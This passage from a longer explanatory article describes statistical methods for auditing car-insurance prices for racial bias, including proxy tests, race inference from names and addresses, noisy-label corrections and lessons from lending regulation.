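The correction raised the standard error of β from 0.024 to 0.040 for Farmers Automobile but lowered it from 0.017 to 0.013 for State Farm Mutual. Across the 34 insurers, the corrected standard error was between 0.69 and 1.78 times the usual one. The correction did not change any verdict on conditional demographic parity under the 5% rule, because the gaps were so large.

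### The coefficient-shift test for proxies

The correction matters far more in a second test, which looks for proxies. The auditor estimates the effect of a suspected proxy on the price twice, first without the protected attribute in the regression and then with it:

shift = (coefficient without the attribute) − (coefficient with it)

A shift in the suspected proxy's coefficient means that the proxy was picking up some of the attribute's association with price. Colorado's draft test for individual variables uses this comparison, as Pope and Sydnor did in 2011. Huang and Hooker applied it to state risk, the only candidate proxy in the data. They flagged an insurer if the shift was statistically significant and more than 10% of the original coefficient.

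To judge significance, the auditor needs the variance of the difference between two estimates:

Var(φ − φ′) = Var(φ) + Var(φ′) − 2 Cov(φ, φ′)

The coefficient is φ when the regression omits the attribute and φ′ when the regression includes it. Both regressions use the same quotes, so the two estimates are positively correlated. According to Huang and Hooker, auditors usually leave out the covariance term, as if the estimates came from separate data. In the Illinois data, including it cut the standard error of the difference between the estimates by 92% on average.

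For Metropolitan Property & Casualty, the coefficient shifts by 12.5%. This is 1.34 standard errors under the usual formula, below the 1.645 needed for significance, but 15.73 under the corrected formula. The correction raises the number of insurers with a significant shift from 0 to 34, of which 16 also exceed the 10% threshold. (Huang and Hooker twice say 17, but their full list supports 16.) Huang and Hooker attribute the usual formula's error to fixed pricing formulas, but estimates from two regressions on the same claims data would also be correlated, so the formula should include the covariance in either case.

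The meaning of the flags is less clear. By a standard regression identity, the shift equals the insurer's racial gap β multiplied by a number that depends only on how minority status, state risk and Chicago are related across the zip codes. That number is the same for every insurer, about 0.092 based on the published figures, so the shift adds no information about an insurer beyond β. Whether the shift exceeds 10% depends on how strongly the insurer's prices follow state risk.

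This can flag insurers with small racial gaps. USAA Casualty has the second-smallest gap but is on the flagged list, with a shift of 11.5%, while State Farm Mutual's gap is more than twice as large and its shift is only 7.4%. A 1% rise in state risk goes with a rise of only about 0.07% in USAA Casualty's premiums, compared with 0.28% in State Farm's, so a small absolute change in USAA Casualty's coefficient produces a large percentage shift. The number of insurers flagged also depends heavily on the threshold, which Huang and Hooker describe as a researcher's judgement. A threshold of 11% would flag 11 insurers, and one of 9% would flag at least 22.

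A more serious problem is that the test can miss a proxy effect when it is applied to prices instead of claims. In the worked portfolio, the unawareness price is 110 + 130X, which includes a €30 proxy effect. A regression of this price on mileage gives a coefficient of 130, and adding the group doesn't change it, because mileage already explains the price completely. If the auditor uses claims as the outcome, the coefficient falls from 130 to 100 when the group is added, which reveals the proxy effect. The US Federal Trade Commission used models of claim costs in 2007 to examine whether credit-based insurance scores acted as a proxy for race. Regulators who have claims data should also use claims as the outcome.

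### The insurers' objection and other limits

The insurance industry objected to ProPublica's original analysis, arguing that the state's average claims are a poor substitute for each insurer's own estimate of risk. The objection is partly valid, because the state's figures cover 2012 to 2014, while the quotes date from 2017, and they average over all insurers' customers. If minority zip codes were riskier for a given insurer than they appear in the state's figures, some of the gap would reflect risk. On average, the three variables in the model explain only 44% of the variation in an insurer's log premiums.

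But the objection doesn't show that better data would close the gap. An insurer could respond by publishing its own expected claims by zip code, and equivalence testing would give it a reason to do so. Huang and Hooker present the audit as an illustration of their method and draw no conclusion about intent.

The audit also covers only one kind of customer and compares prices only between areas. Each zip code counts equally, however many people live there, and a white driver in a minority zip code gets the same quote as her Black neighbour. Because the schoolteacher always has excellent credit, the audit can't detect whether insurers' use of credit scores raises premiums for minority drivers. The total difference between what Black and white drivers pay could be larger or smaller than the gaps between areas.

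### When nobody has recorded the attribute

An audit of individual customers needs to know each customer's group, and insurers often don't. (Legal bans are only part of the reason. The Commission's guidelines on sex, for example, still let EU insurers collect it for internal purposes such as monitoring their portfolios.) In the United States, the common workaround is to infer race from a person's surname and address:

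P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) · P(area | race)

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and an area is home to 0.3% of all Black people in the country and 0.1% of all white people. Someone with that surname who lives in that area then has a 0.75 probability of being Black. The version in Colorado's draft also uses first names. The formula assumes that name and address are unrelated among people of the same race. This assumption fails when relatives live near one another.

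Xin and colleagues tested how guessing people's race affects an audit. They assigned about 1.85 million registered voters in North Carolina, who had reported their own race, the average monthly premium for their zip code, age and sex. They then estimated the racial gaps twice, once with reported race and once with race inferred from names and addresses.

Misclassifying voters' race should make the groups' premiums look more alike, because the gap between the labelled groups blends the true gaps between races. Of the voters the method labelled Black, 74% were Black and 22% were white, while 11% of those it labelled white were Black. By reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. Misclassification at these rates would reduce the gap to $1.71.

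Yet the gap actually rose:

| Black–white gap in monthly premium | Reported race | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | $2.66 | $3.42 |
| Controls for age and sex | $2.55 | $3.26 |
| Also area income, poverty and unemployment | $1.74 | $2.27 |

The estimate for Black voters rose because the method's errors follow geography. The method tends to assign people to the most common group where they live, so it mislabels Black voters in mostly white areas and white voters in mostly Black ones. If premiums are higher in mostly Black areas, the label "Black" is then more closely associated with high premiums than race itself is. With controls, the estimates for Asian and Hispanic voters barely changed.

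The premiums in this dataset vary only with zip code, age and sex, so geographic errors matter more than they would for real premiums. Still, an overstatement of about 30% could decide a case. An insurer with a true gap of 4% would appear to have a gap of 5.2%, above Colorado's draft limit.

Overall accuracy figures do little to reveal this. Xin and colleagues report 74% accuracy for Black voters, but that figure is the share of the method's "Black" labels that were correct. The method identified only 65% of the voters who reported that they were Black. Xin and colleagues recommend treating an audit with inferred race as a diagnostic tool, not a definitive measure of discrimination.

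Another option is the trusted third party that Zhang and colleagues propose, whose records may contain deliberate errors to protect privacy. If there are two groups and each record is correct with probability π, their correction counts every customer in both groups, with weights

π / (2π − 1) in the recorded group and −(1 − π) / (2π − 1) in the other

At π = 0.9, a driver recorded in group a counts as 1.125 drivers in group a and −0.125 in group b. The negative weights cancel the errors on average. At π = 0.55 the weights are 5.5 and −4.5, so the estimates become very unstable unless the portfolio is large.

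When π is unknown, Zhang and colleagues estimate it from customers whose other characteristics leave no doubt about their group. They take π to be the share of those customers whose group is recorded correctly. If a portfolio has no such customers, the method underestimates π, which they warn is more harmful than overestimating it. In the worked portfolio, where π = 0.9, 80% of high-mileage drivers belong to group b but only 74% are recorded as group b. The method would take 0.74 as π and conclude that every high-mileage driver belongs to group b and every low-mileage driver to group a. It would then have no claims from which to estimate what a low-mileage driver in group b costs.

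### The experience of lenders

Lenders faced these problems first. US law forbids them to discriminate by race. It also generally bars them from asking borrowers their race, except for mortgages, where they must record it. From 2013, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used estimates of borrowers' race in a series of cases over car loans. In the first, the bureau and the Justice Department ordered Ally Bank to pay borrowers $80 million in compensation. Republican staff of a House committee called this method of estimating race "junk science".

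Mortgage records contain the borrower's actual race, so they can be used to check results based on inferred race. According to Xin and colleagues, two studies from 2014 and 2018 found that inferred race exaggerated racial gaps, while later work on loans found that it could also understate them. The North Carolina results are consistent with these mixed findings. The direction of the error depends on the market, so a regulator can't use one correction factor for all markets.

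In *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2026) examine which variables make a lender's model unfair. Huang and Hooker find this diagnosis useful but object to the use of significance tests to judge fairness. Suppose a lender approves 80% of one group and 79% of another. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the difference is not significant and the lender passes, but with 100,000 in each, the difference is significant and the lender fails. The lender would pass both times under an equivalence test with a tolerance of 5 percentage points.

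In lending, as in insurance, unawareness (leaving protected attributes out of a model) does not necessarily remove bias. Huang and Hooker cite a 2021 study by Fu, Huang and Singh that found racial and gender bias in algorithms for peer-to-peer loans even when they used neither attribute. They also cite Hu and colleagues (2025), who found that algorithms trained on biased human decisions about small loans partly reduced that bias, and that removing the bias from the training data reduced it further.

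### What quotes can show about individuals

Fixed pricing formulas complicate tests of group averages, but they make individual comparisons easy. If an auditor requests quotes for two drivers who differ only in that one drives 500 kilometres more a year, the difference in price has no sampling error. By changing one characteristic at a time, an auditor could map every sudden jump in an insurer's prices.

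Whether a price difference is unfair depends on how similarity between customers is measured, and none of the rules described here specifies a measure. The Illinois quotes are all for the same driver, so a measure that ignored location would count every price difference as unequal treatment, while one that included local claims would count fewer of them. New York's rule, which refers to similarly situated customers, comes closest to an individual standard, but the insurer has to decide who is similarly situated.

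In the EU, an auditor can also use paired quotes to check that changing the stated sex doesn't change the price. This test is pointless for race because the application form doesn't ask about it, so the direct effect of race is zero by design.

The total effect of race is much harder to audit. The Illinois and North Carolina data both hold a driver's credit, record and car fixed, which excludes any effect race might have on the premium through those factors. In the Illinois data, only the effect through place of residence remains, and comparing areas does not show where a particular driver would have lived had her race been different.

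An auditor could request a second quote for the driver as she would have been in the other group. In the worked portfolio, for example, her mileage would be 0.6 higher. The two quotes would give the exact price difference under that assumption, but the auditor could not tell from them whether 0.6 was right.
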